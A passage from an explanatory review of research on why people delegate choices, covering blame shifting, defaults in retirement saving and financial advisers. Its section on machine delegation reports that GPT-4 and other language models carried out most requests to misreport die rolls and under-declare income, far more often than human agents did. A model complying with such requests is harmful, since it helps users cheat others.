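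Keeping a choice secret prevents blame, but the person who made it may still feel regret or responsibility. For example, a person who books a bad hotel for her boss may feel responsible for his poor night even if he never learns who booked it. Experiments can separate this sense of responsibility from the fear of blame by keeping the decision maker anonymous.

### Choosing for other people

In 2016, Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published a series of experiments on delegating choices. Steffel's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) reports that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when making it for others as when making it for themselves. In one experiment, participants imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel for a business trip, and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often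 when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were two-star rather than five-star hotels, according to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*.

This could be because people don't know what their boss likes. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the boss would know who had booked the hotel, and others that he wouldn't. Participants delegated more when he would know, which suggests they wanted to avoid blame, since both groups knew equally little about his tastes. But even when he wouldn't know, they delegated more than people who were booking for themselves. Steffel attributes this to the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome. That is plausible, though uncertainty about the boss's tastes could explain some of the difference.

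Participants also cared about whether the delegate could take the blame. They preferred to delegate to a co-worker with relevant expertise, but when all the options were unappealing, they also delegated to people without it. They were less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to subordinates, regardless of who was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway.

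Putting off the decision or flipping a coin did not serve the same purpose as delegating, since neither makes anyone else responsible. A coin may have spared the students in Dwenger and colleagues' study some regret over their vouchers, but a boss who ends up in a two-star hotel will probably still blame the person who flipped the coin.

Steffel thinks these results help explain why managers sometimes keep decisions that their staff could make more efficiently. A manager who expects blame for whatever her staff decide has less to gain from delegating. Steffel cites John Stumpf, who resigned as head of the American bank Wells Fargo after widespread anger that he had not known about fraudulent sales practices or done more to stop them.

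People differ greatly in how much they mind being responsible for others. In a 2018 study in *Science*, Micah Edelson and colleagues let participants either decide whether to take a gamble or defer to their group. The decision affected either the participant's payoff alone or the whole group's. People deferred more when it affected the group. Edelson and colleagues call this responsibility aversion. Their use of the term is narrower than Dwenger and colleagues' because it covers only choices that affect others. A group may know more than any one of its members, but this is true in both situations, so it can't explain the increase. Edelson and colleagues think people want to be more certain before they choose for others. Participants whose behaviour changed least between the two situations tended to score higher on measures of leadership.

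### How much punishment a delegate absorbs

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting victims punish the people who had treated them unfairly. In their experiment, four people share 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One of them, the dictator, can split the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player, the delegate, and 1 each for two receivers. He can also pass the decision to the delegate, who must choose between the same two splits.

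The experimenters then pick one receiver at random, who can give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players. Both receivers state in advance what they would do in each situation. Most of the ordinary reasons for delegating are absent, because the dictator and the delegate earn the same under either split, the delegate has no special expertise, and the decision takes almost no effort. The table shows the average number of points the receivers took away.

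| What happened | From the dictator | From the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator delegated, delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating reduced the punishment the dictator received for an unfair split by about 70%. The combined punishment of the dictator and the delegate hardly changed (5.02 points against 5.27), so most of the blame the dictator avoided fell on the delegate.

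The dictators seem to have expected this. When the receivers couldn't punish anyone, 66% of dictators chose the unfair split themselves and 17% delegated. When the receivers could punish, only 17% chose the unfair split themselves and 56% delegated. This was also the most profitable thing to do. Since 40% of the delegates chose the unfair split, a dictator who delegated could expect

0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) ≈ 5.93 points

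compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split himself and 4.80 for choosing the fair one. A dictator who cared only about money would therefore have delegated, so the 56% figure says little about whether people find deciding unpleasant.

The six dictators out of 35 who delegated when nobody could punish them are more informative, because they risked getting 5 points instead of 9 for no material benefit. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that such people may have wanted the larger payoff without having to see themselves as greedy. But six is a very small sample, and some may have delegated without much thought.

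Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of each player's responsibility for an unfair split. It is the player's share of the total increase in the probability of that split caused by the players' moves. For example, in one variant the dictator could only choose the fair split or delegate the choice. People in a separate session guessed, on average, that 62% of dictators would delegate and that 39% of delegates would then be unfair. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is therefore 0.62 × 0.39, or about 24%. Delegating raises it to 39%, and the delegate's unfair choice raises it to 100%. The dictator caused 15 of the 76 percentage points of increase, so he is about 20% responsible.

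In the main game, people expected delegates to be about as fair as dictators. Delegating therefore barely changes the probability of an unfair split, and a measure of responsibility based on that change makes the dictator only about 2% responsible on average. This measure explained 42% of the variation in punishments, compared with 21% for a measure based on how unfair the outcome was and 29% for one based on how unkind the player's action was. However, it seems to underestimate how much blame stays with the dictator. When a delegate chose an unfair split, the dictator lost 25% of the points that receivers took from the two players in the main game and 35% in the variant. People may also blame someone for passing up the chance to prevent a bad outcome, even if he did nothing to make it more likely.

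A third version replaced the human delegate with a die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, the receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. This 36% reduction was about half the reduction with a human delegate, so delegating to a die still shifted some of the blame. Fewer dictators delegated to the die than to a person (39% against 56%), but the samples were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

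Receivers did not learn to see through the trick with experience. When 96 people played the game for ten rounds in changing groups, the pattern of punishment stayed the same. Dictators delegated in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

### Intermediaries with little or no power

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the delegate had a real choice, so receivers could reasonably blame him. In other experiments, people escaped some punishment by using an intermediary who could barely affect the result.

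Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, gave one player $10 to split with a poorer player. She could instead sell the right to split it to an intermediary, who had no say in whether to buy or at what price. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings, but not the intermediary's. The fourth player cut her earnings by an average of $5.22 when she kept the whole $10, but by $4.30 when she sold the right for $10, which also left the poorer player with nothing.

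This reduction was only 18%, and it depended on the set-up. In a variant where the money was taken from someone instead of withheld, using a third party made no significant difference. Even in the main game, fewer than half of the punishers (28 of 64) were harsher on the direct route more often than on the indirect one. Everyone played each role in turn, and those who sold the right were more lenient towards others who sold it. They may have sincerely thought that selling was less bad, or they may have been excusing themselves.

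Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, went further and let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Punishers were still more lenient towards dictators who used the intermediary, and they punished the intermediary more than when the dictator chose directly. Intermediaries who could only start a random draw did not receive this extra punishment. So a delegate apparently has to make some choice to attract blame, even if that choice could not have helped anybody. Steffel's participants thought subordinates couldn't take the blame for them, but Oexl's results suggest that people may sometimes underestimate how readily others will blame whoever made the final choice.

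Using an intermediary can also make the outcome worse for the people affected. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided than when participants decided for themselves, and in many cases close to nothing, even though the agents had no direct incentive to favour the people who hired them. Hamman and colleagues attribute this to responsibility being spread between the two, since the person hiring never chooses the selfish split and the agent is only doing a job.

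In *Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016), two senders knew which of five boxes held a prize for a third person, and one of them would send her a message saying which box to open. In some rounds, both senders would earn about €8 if she opened a different box, so lying paid. Each sender could use his own message or let the other sender's message be used. In those rounds, 31% left it to the other sender, compared with 10% when lying did not pay.

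Senders who would have told the truth themselves delegated more often (47%) than those who would have lied (27%). About four in five messages were lies, so an honest sender who delegated had a good chance of profiting from a lie he hadn't told. Senders who delegated also gave more to a stranger afterwards, which suggests that some of them still felt guilty. In a similar experiment by Erat, which Kandul and Kirchkamp cite, receivers never learned who had sent the message, yet roughly 30% of senders delegated, so those senders can't have been worried about blame.

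Delegation can backfire when it looks like an attempt to dodge responsibility. *Shifting Blame?* (2017) reports that people punished more when a spokesperson gave them bad news than when the decision maker did. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret than to explain why the decision was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken this as blame shifting.

Some firms openly offer to take the blame for unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy that supplies temporary executives to troubled companies. Its advertising says that such an executive can make the unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent managers start out "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Similarly, an investor who loses money can blame a fund manager. People who want credit for a good deed do better to act directly, since Coffman also found that people reward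 charitable donations less when the money goes through an intermediary.

### Machines as delegates

Evidence is mixed on whether people can shift blame to a machine, which seems badly suited to taking it because punishing a machine achieves nothing. The economists Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had people decide, together with either another person or a computer, how to divide money. They found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small and insignificant difference in how selfishly they chose. But in an experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

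Feier and colleagues' result is surprising given that Bartling and Fischbacher's die protected dictators less well than a human delegate did. Perhaps onlookers see an artificial agent as carrying out a task and so can treat the bad result as its failure, whereas rolling a die with known odds is a gamble that the dictator chose to take.

The largest set of experiments on machine delegation is about dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants in total. In the first, 597 people each saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time got 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and the experiment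 tested three ways of instructing it.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without spelling out how to cheat. This fits the last two rows, but it does not explain why honesty fell to 75% when people had to write the cheating into the rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial may also exaggerate the effect. Probably only the accuracy end of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who carelessly left it near that end would count as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers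 analysed the reported numbers.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half did so whichever type of instruction they could give. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as participants in the first experiment, who had no choice about delegating. So the chance to cheat without saying so didn't seem to make people more likely to delegate, although it affected what they did when they delegated.

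The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a large language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions in the die task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a similar task about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, people asked the machine to declare a slightly smaller share of their income than they asked a human to (82.9% against 85.0%).

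Human and AI agents differed far more in how they responded than in the instructions they received. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research, reports that human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human agents could earn a bonus for following instructions, so many of them gave up money to avoid cheating for somebody else.

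Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

In both the die and the tax experiments, participants did the task themselves and delegated it to both kinds of agent. Afterwards, 74% in each experiment said they would rather do it themselves in future, even though they had just seen how delegation could help them cheat. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. These are stated preferences about a tedious task with little money at stake.

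### Less blame without less power

People can avoid accountability without wanting less power over the result. In Coffman's experiment, the first player left the poorer player with nothing by setting a price of $10, and escaped some of the punishment without giving up any control. In the experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who turned the dial to maximum profit got the result they wanted without having to type it in. Participants in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues gave up the decision itself, but they could usually expect the agents they hired to produce a selfish outcome.

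Dictators in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment lost some control by delegating, since 60% of delegates chose the fair split. They accepted this loss when delegating reduced their punishment, but mostly kept the decision when nobody could punish them. In the earlier inequality, the points that receivers took away lower V(self), so delegating to avoid losing them provides no evidence about i, the intrinsic value of control.

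The discomfort of feeling responsible for other people does play a part in delegation, and secrecy doesn't remove that discomfort. The best evidence here comes from Steffel's anonymous hotel bookers and Edelson and colleagues' participants. Both groups were choosing for someone else, so the results may not apply to decisions that affect only the person making them.

An experiment could separate fear of blame from dislike of holding power over other people by offering dictators a delegate who openly takes responsibility but secretly follows their orders. Dictators who only feared blame would have good reason to accept, while those who disliked the power would gain nothing because they would still be making the decision.

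## Defaults: wanting one or just staying with one

People who leave a decision to a doctor or a co-worker usually have to say so, but people who accept a default need do nothing, which makes it hard to tell what they wanted. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both changed their laws to let drivers pay less for car insurance if they gave up some of their right to sue. The default was the cheaper policy in New Jersey and the full one in Pennsylvania. About 20% of drivers in New Jersey ended up with the full right to sue, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, according to research by Eric Johnson and colleagues that Madrian and Shea (2000) cite in *The Power of Suggestion*.

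Drivers in the two states are very unlikely to have differed that much in their feelings about lawsuits. Someone who kept the default may have delegated the choice, trusting the state to pick a sensible policy. Or she may not have delegated anything, because she didn't care which policy she had, meant to change it later, or never noticed that there was a choice.

Most of the research on this question is about retirement saving, where employers set the defaults and keep good records. According to NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, about 40% of US private-sector workers take part in savings plans with automatic enrolment, in which the employer signs people up unless they decline. A 2022 law requires most new 401(k) plans to work this way.

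### An employer changes the default

In a 2001 paper, Madrian and Shea studied a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its staff had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join the 401(k) plan. After that, the company enrolled new hires automatically. Unless they said otherwise, it put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, which holds low-risk, short-term debt.

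One company began enrolling new staff in its 401(k) plan automatically, with a default contribution rate of 3% invested in a money market fund. Among people who had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. The company had also stopped making new staff wait a year before joining, but this seems to have made almost no difference. Of all the new hires, 61% kept both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier staff had picked.

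The default also led some people who would have saved anyway to save less. Madrian and Shea calculated that if automatic enrolment had only added new savers at 3%, about 53% of new hires would have been contributing at that rate. The actual figure was 65%, so around 12% of new hires were probably saving 3% when they would otherwise have chosen something else, usually a higher rate.

Nearly everyone who opted out of the plan did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at about 85%. But the share of participants who still had the default contribution rate and fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. Most new hires therefore seem to have been content to be in the plan, or to have become so once they had some savings, while many seem to have disliked the default rate or fund but been slow to change it. Workers who trusted the company's choices would have had less reason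 to change them, although some may have trusted them at first and learned more later.

### How delay can look like consent

We would expect this slow drift away from the default if people kept putting off the change, like the worker in *How are Preferences Revealed?* who always meant to fix her pension contribution soon. Suppose changing her plan takes a worker effort worth 60 on the day she does it and gains her 10 a month from then on. Suppose also that she values everything after today at 70% of its worth, which economists call present bias. The table shows how large the loss from changing on each date feels to her today.

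| When she changes the plan | Effort | Gains missed by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Tomorrow | 42 | 0.2 | 42.2 |
| In one month | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| In three months | 42 | 21 | 63 |

Changing the plan tomorrow always feels much better than changing it today, so she puts it off every day. After a year she has lost 120, twice the 60 she would have lost by making the effort, without ever wanting the default. If she valued the future as much as the present, she would compare 60 today with 60.3 tomorrow and change the plan at once.

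She mistakenly believes that she will act tomorrow. If she knew that the alternative to acting today was never acting, she would act today, as long as she expected to stay in the job for at least nine months. The bottom row shows that acting today would also be the better option if her next chance to change the plan were three months away, so a deadline could get her to do what she already planned to do.

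### Deadlines, reminders and bad defaults

A financial services company accidentally ran something close to this test. Until November 1997, it asked new staff to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan, and only about 5% didn't return it. Anyone who didn't join at that point had to wait until the following January. The company later replaced the form with a phone number that staff could call at any time. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, found that after three months, 69% of those who had to answer had joined, compared with 41% of those who could call. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%, and after 42 months it was still 5 percentage points behind the first.

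After accounting for age, pay and similar factors, people who had to answer also chose much the same saving rates as the others had reached after thirty months. So they don't seem to have been rushed into a choice they didn't want, and most of the gap in the early months was due to delay rather than a wish to stay out of the plan. The company changed from paper to phone at the same time, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. But the company also made the plan more attractive in other ways, which should have narrowed the gap.

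Inattention seems to matter less than delay. Carroll and colleagues studied a retirement savings survey sent to 1,503 employees of another company who hadn't joined its plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so had thought about their savings, four (3.3%) joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't reply. Four people is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that a reminder is enough.

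*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding a 50% matching contribution. Based on further experiments, the researchers attributed most of the effect to present bias and the mental effort of working through different savings plans. Automatically enrolled employees were also more likely to choose to save after the study ended. A default that people didn't ask for may therefore change what they want, which makes it harder to infer their wishes from their later behaviour.

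Bad defaults also help show whether people want a default or just stay with it. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied one in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so 12% was probably a poor rate to stop at. Employees who stayed there earned about a third less than the researchers would have predicted from their colleagues' saving habits. It seems unlikely that low-paid workers were especially keen to contribute 12% of their pay for no match. Some may have trusted the employer, but the researchers suggest that lower-paid people find it harder to face such decisions.

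People do leave defaults that cost them enough. Some American states require employers without a pension plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts, with contributions that rise automatically. *Automatic Enrollment and Optimal Defaults in a Second-Best Setting* (Willingham, 2025) found that savers who faced higher default contribution rates were more likely to leave the default and save nothing. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found that only 40% of employees in the company plans it studied went along with the first automatic rise in their contributions.

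### What is left after a few years

If workers kept the default because they wanted their employer to manage their saving, its effects should last. Choi and colleagues found that much of the effect disappears. Employees often leave the company, sometimes before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and many withdraw their savings when they go. Once they allowed for this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run, and automatic increases added another 0.3%. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, the initial estimate for automatic enrolment was 1.84%, and workers withdrew 42% of their balances when they left a job. Some of them surely needed the money. Willingham, by contrast, found that savers in the state programmes mostly kept their savings after changing jobs.

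Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) used data from over 100 American plans and a survey of British workers. Automatic enrolment raised saving a lot after 12 months but only modestly after 36. In an earlier version of the paper, he attributes the smaller gain to employees saving less later to make up for having saved more at the start. The default seems to have temporarily moved these workers away from their own savings target without changing it.

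He also estimated that hassle equivalent to about $250 is enough to keep people at the default. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because they ignored that a worker who saves nothing this year can save more next year. By his estimate, staying at a default shows only that changing it wasn't worth about $250 to the worker. Part of that hassle is paperwork and part is the effort of working out what to choose, a distinction Luco draws in research on people switching between pension funds. Only the second part gives people a reason to want somebody else to decide.

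Swedish savers also stayed with choices they had made themselves. In 2000, the government added individual investment accounts to the public pension. It put savers who did nothing into a default fund, but urged people to pick their own funds. Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018), in *When Nudges Are Forever*, followed all 7.3 million savers until 2016 and found that the effects of this initial steering lasted nearly two decades. If inertia keeps people in funds they chose as well as in the default, sixteen years in the default fund doesn't show that a saver wanted it. Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* points out that the long menu, with almost 900 funds by 2018, may also have made the default more attractive. The researchers warn against generalising from this one case.

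### Whether forcing a choice is paternalistic

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein argues that requiring everyone to state a choice on a form can itself be paternalistic, even though nobody steers them towards an answer. His argument rests on the claim that many people, if asked, would rather leave decisions about their health or retirement plans to an institution they trust. An employer who insists that these people choose, on the grounds that choosing is good for them, is overriding their wishes. In *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?* (2016), Sunstein applies the same argument to hospitals, insurers and doctors.

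As an alternative to requiring choice, Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, proposes "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default if they prefer. As with other second-order decisions, he weighs the burden of deciding against the harm from mistakes. Defaults suit complex and unfamiliar matters, while active choice suits matters that people understand well and in which their situations differ.

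With the earlier numbers, forcing 100 workers to choose costs them 60 each, or 6,000 in total. A worker who would otherwise have kept an unsuitable default for five years gains 600 by changing. Forced choice therefore produces a net gain if more than ten of the 100 are like her, provided that they choose well. The other workers each spend effort worth 60 and stay with the default anyway, and theirs is the complaint Sunstein has in mind.

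But forcing a choice doesn't override the wishes of a worker who has wanted to change her plan for a year and keeps putting it off. The deadline helps her do it. Sunstein's argument therefore depends on how many people want someone else to decide and how many are only slow to act, and we can't tell this from the number who stay with the default. Carroll and colleagues accept that active choice is "still a type of paternalism", but they point out that it doesn't presuppose an answer. An employer may also require a choice for reasons other than the worker's good, for example because it doesn't know what would suit her and doesn't want the responsibility of guessing.

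Sunstein himself raises another objection, that people learn and develop their own preferences and values by choosing, which may justify making them choose even when they'd rather not. This is more persuasive for repeated decisions, such as how much to save, than for a one-off choice between two pension schemes. Leaving the decision to an institution also means trusting whoever sets the default, and Reuter's review of research on workplace saving lists conflicts of interest in plan design among the problems.

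### Looking for people who ask for a default

Sunstein writes that people may be willing to pay a considerable amount to have an institution choose for them. This is a conjecture, since he doesn't report any prices. None of the pension studies above asked savers to pick between choosing and having a default, or to pay for either.

Adding a "choose for me" box to the form wouldn't settle the matter, because the worker who puts things off would tick it to avoid the effort today while still planning to change the plan tomorrow. The test would have to make the delegated choice binding. If ticking the box committed her to the default for a year, she would decide now, since she would lose 60 by deciding now but 42 for the later effort plus 84 in missed gains by ticking the box. People who still ticked it would be those who trusted the default, didn't care, or found choosing very unpleasant. Charging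 a small fee for the box would help to identify those who didn't care.

When one employer moved from a traditional pension to individual savings accounts, it gave existing staff a single, irrevocable choice between the two. Those who didn't choose were permanently placed in the new plan if they were under 45 and kept in the old one if they were older. *Incorporating Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* compares employees on either side of the cutoff and finds that making a plan the default raised the share who ended up in it by 60 percentage points. Employees of 44 and 45 have nearly identical needs, so with an effect this large, most of them can't have had a strong preference for either plan. They also couldn't plan to switch later. Some may have trusted a rule that took their age into account, but others may have missed the deadline or never read the letter.

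The evidence that people want a ready-made option is clearer when they had to act to get it. Carroll and colleagues describe Quick Enrollment, in which employees outside a 401(k) plan received a postcard with a contribution rate and a mix of investments already filled in. They could sign it and post it back, or join on their own terms through the usual channels. The postcard, and an online version that fixed only the investments, raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points. These employees could have stayed out by doing nothing, so inertia can't explain why they signed. But they may have valued the convenience of the postcard as much as the chance to let someone else choose.

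Longer-serving staff at the company Madrian and Shea studied provide similar evidence. The company never enrolled them automatically, so they had to name a fund to join the plan. Those who joined before the money market fund became the default for new hires rarely put money in it, while those who joined afterward were much more likely to. The late joiners may have been more cautious or less knowledgeable than the early ones, but Madrian and Shea think that at least some took the default as advice from the company. According to Carroll and colleagues, the late joiners didn't treat the 3% rate that way.

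The difference makes sense, because a company may well know more than its staff about funds, but it doesn't know about their debts, children or spouses' savings. In another survey, workers said on average that they should be saving 14% of their pay, close to what many financial experts would recommend, and two-thirds said they were saving too little. On this evidence, many savers want someone else to pick their investments, but there is little sign that they want a default saving rate. A deadline for choosing one may serve them better.

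## Why investors pay financial advisers

A saver who stays with a default may never have made a decision, but someone who hires a financial adviser has decided to do so and pays the adviser every year. If she invests 100,000 at 5% a year without an adviser, she has about 432,000 after 30 years. If an adviser takes 1% of the money each year, she earns 4% and ends up with about 324,000. The fee reduces her final savings by a quarter, so she presumably thinks she is getting something for it.

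### Portfolios that follow the adviser

Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined whether advisers pick better investments, or ones that suit the client better. They used records from four large Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients, and found no sign that advisers were good at picking funds or timing the market. The average client paid nearly 2.7% of her assets a year in fees. That was about 1.7 percentage points more than the cost of a target-date fund, which moves savers from shares to bonds on a fixed schedule as they approach retirement. If investments returned 5% a year before fees, a 2.7% fee would leave the saver above with about 198,000.

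Advisers adjusted portfolios to their clients, but not very much. The least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in shares and the most risk-tolerant about 80%. But all the client information in the records, including risk tolerance, age, income and occupation, explained only 13% of the variation in how much clients held in shares. People who work in finance held slightly more shares than other clients, even though their pay tends to fall when share prices do, which is a reason to hold fewer.

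Knowing who the adviser was raised the proportion of variation explained from 13% to 32%. A client who moved from a cautious adviser (at the 25th percentile) to a bolder one (at the 75th) could expect to have 20 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares. Bold clients may seek out bold advisers, so Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had changed advisers. This let them account for lasting differences between clients, including ones missing from the records, and the adviser still mattered a great deal. Over half of the advisers also had investments at their own firm, and the best predictor of a client's holdings was her adviser's own holdings.

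*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. They traded often, chased past returns, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. (Research in this area usually measures returns against a passive benchmark, so this doesn't mean that they lost 3% of their money every year.) Many people suspect advisers of recommending expensive funds for the commissions, but these advisers held such funds themselves, and continued to after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to reassure.

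These advisers seem to have been sincere but wrong. A client who hires one because she thinks he knows more is delegating for an ordinary reason, but she overestimates V(delegate) in the earlier inequality. Advisers may still help people in ways that portfolio records don't capture, such as setting savings goals or paying less tax.

### Paying for the nerve to invest

Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, propose that clients pay mainly for peace of mind. (Shleifer and Vishny had co-founded a money management firm, and Vishny still had a stake in it.) The paper compares advisers to doctors. Many patients want to see their own doctor even when another is equally qualified and would recommend the same treatment, and many investors are too nervous to buy shares alone but will buy them with the help of someone they trust. Trust in this sense comes from familiarity, personal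 relationships and advertising, not past performance.

In the model, an investor divides her savings between a safe asset, such as a bank account, and a risky one, such as shares. Risk aversion is a number that measures how much she minds the ups and downs of the risky asset, and trusting an adviser lowers it. She chooses the amount of shares that suits her best, and her gain compared with leaving everything in the bank is then

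gain = (return − fee)² / (2 × risk aversion × variance)

Here the return is what shares are expected to earn above the safe rate, and the variance measures how much that return fluctuates. Suppose shares earn on average 5 percentage points more than the safe rate, with a variance of 0.04. Suppose also that a trusted adviser lowers the investor's risk aversion from 5 to 2.5 and charges 1% of the money she puts in shares.

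| | Alone | With a trusted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Share of savings in shares | 25% | 40% |
| Expected extra return after the fee | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| Cost to her of bearing the risk | 0.625% | 0.8% |
| Gain | 0.625% | 0.8% |

The investor is better off with the adviser, even though he has no skill and anyone could buy the same shares for less. She would stay with him until his fee reached about 1.46%.

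In the model, competition doesn't push fees down to cost, because an investor will pay extra to stay with an adviser she trusts more than his rivals. If investors trusted all advisers equally, they would go to the cheapest. Gennaioli and colleagues calculate that fees can reach a quarter of the return above the safe rate, or 1.25% in this example. They also show that advisers have little reason to correct a client's mistakes. A client who is convinced that technology shares will soar will invest more in them and accept a higher fee, so an adviser profits from selling them to her even if he knows they are overpriced.

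Whether the client is better off depends on how we count her feelings. The table shows each portfolio's value given how she feels while holding it. If we judge both by her nervous attitude, with a risk aversion of 5, the adviser's portfolio is worth nothing to her, because the 1.6% extra return only just makes up for the risk. If we judge both by her calmer attitude, the portfolio she chose alone gains her 0.94% and the adviser's gains her 0.8%. Either way, she would do better alone, so the adviser's only advantage in this example is that he makes her calmer. That may well be worth paying for, just as people pay for reassurance from doctors. Gennaioli and colleagues accept that trust may be partly illusory, but argue that even then, advisers may help people who would otherwise be afraid to buy any shares.

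The fee in the model also applies only to money in shares. If the adviser charged 1% on all her money, her gain would fall to 0.25%, and she would be better off investing alone, even counting her peace of mind.

### Whether advisers make people braver

Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues (2018), in *Financial Advisors and Risk-Taking*, tested whether advisers get people to take more risk. In 2001, new rules required Canadian fund dealers and their advisers outside Quebec to register and meet stricter standards, which seems to have driven some out of business. The share of households with an adviser, initially about 40%, fell by about 4 percentage points compared with Quebec. The researchers used this change to estimate that having an adviser raised the share of a household's money in risky assets by 30 percentage points, mostly by getting people to invest who would otherwise have held no shares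 or funds. The estimate is based on the few households whose use of an adviser depended on the rules, so the effect on a typical client could be quite different.

The same researchers also studied clients who had to change advisers before the 2007–2009 financial crisis because theirs had retired, resigned or died. These clients were 8 percentage points less likely to stay invested throughout the crisis. Because they hadn't chosen to switch, this is fairly good evidence that a long relationship with an adviser helps people stay invested when markets fall. In a laboratory test by Weber, Germann and Loos (*Trust and Delegated Investing*), investors also took substantially more risk with managers who had returned more money in an earlier trust game, even when those managers charged more.

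But if shares earn 5 percentage points more a year than safe assets, holding 30 percentage points more of a portfolio in shares adds only 1.5% a year, less than the 2 to 3% that the researchers estimate advice costs. The extra shares also make the portfolio riskier. The researchers conclude that encouraging people to take risks may not be enough to explain why households rely on advisers.

A client of a money doctor may give up little control. In the model, she still decides whom to hire and how much to put in shares. She may also be paying for more than trust. *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, a 2022 paper by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues, found in an online experiment that people were more likely to delegate an investment if they trusted the delegate or tended to shift blame onto others.

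### Paying to avoid a coin flip

Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, set out to separate these motives with about 800 people in the UK whom they recruited online. In the main experiment, which they ran in 2022 and 2023, 589 people each made three sets of five investment choices, all of them bets on a virtual coin. The sets differed in difficulty:

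- Trivial: choose between two identical bets, for example one that pays £5 on heads and nothing on tails, and one that does the reverse.
- Simple: choose one of six bets that differ in risk and average payoff, including two that are worse than others on the list.
- Complex: spread 100 units across six such bets using sliders.

Participants had to make the first four choices in each set themselves. For the fifth, they could copy the choice of one of five earlier participants. The computer flipped the coin again, so they copied the bet but not its result. Copying cost 10p in some groups and £1 in others, but participants paid only if the experimenters drew that set for payment. The chance of that was one in three, so the expected cost was about 3p or 33p.

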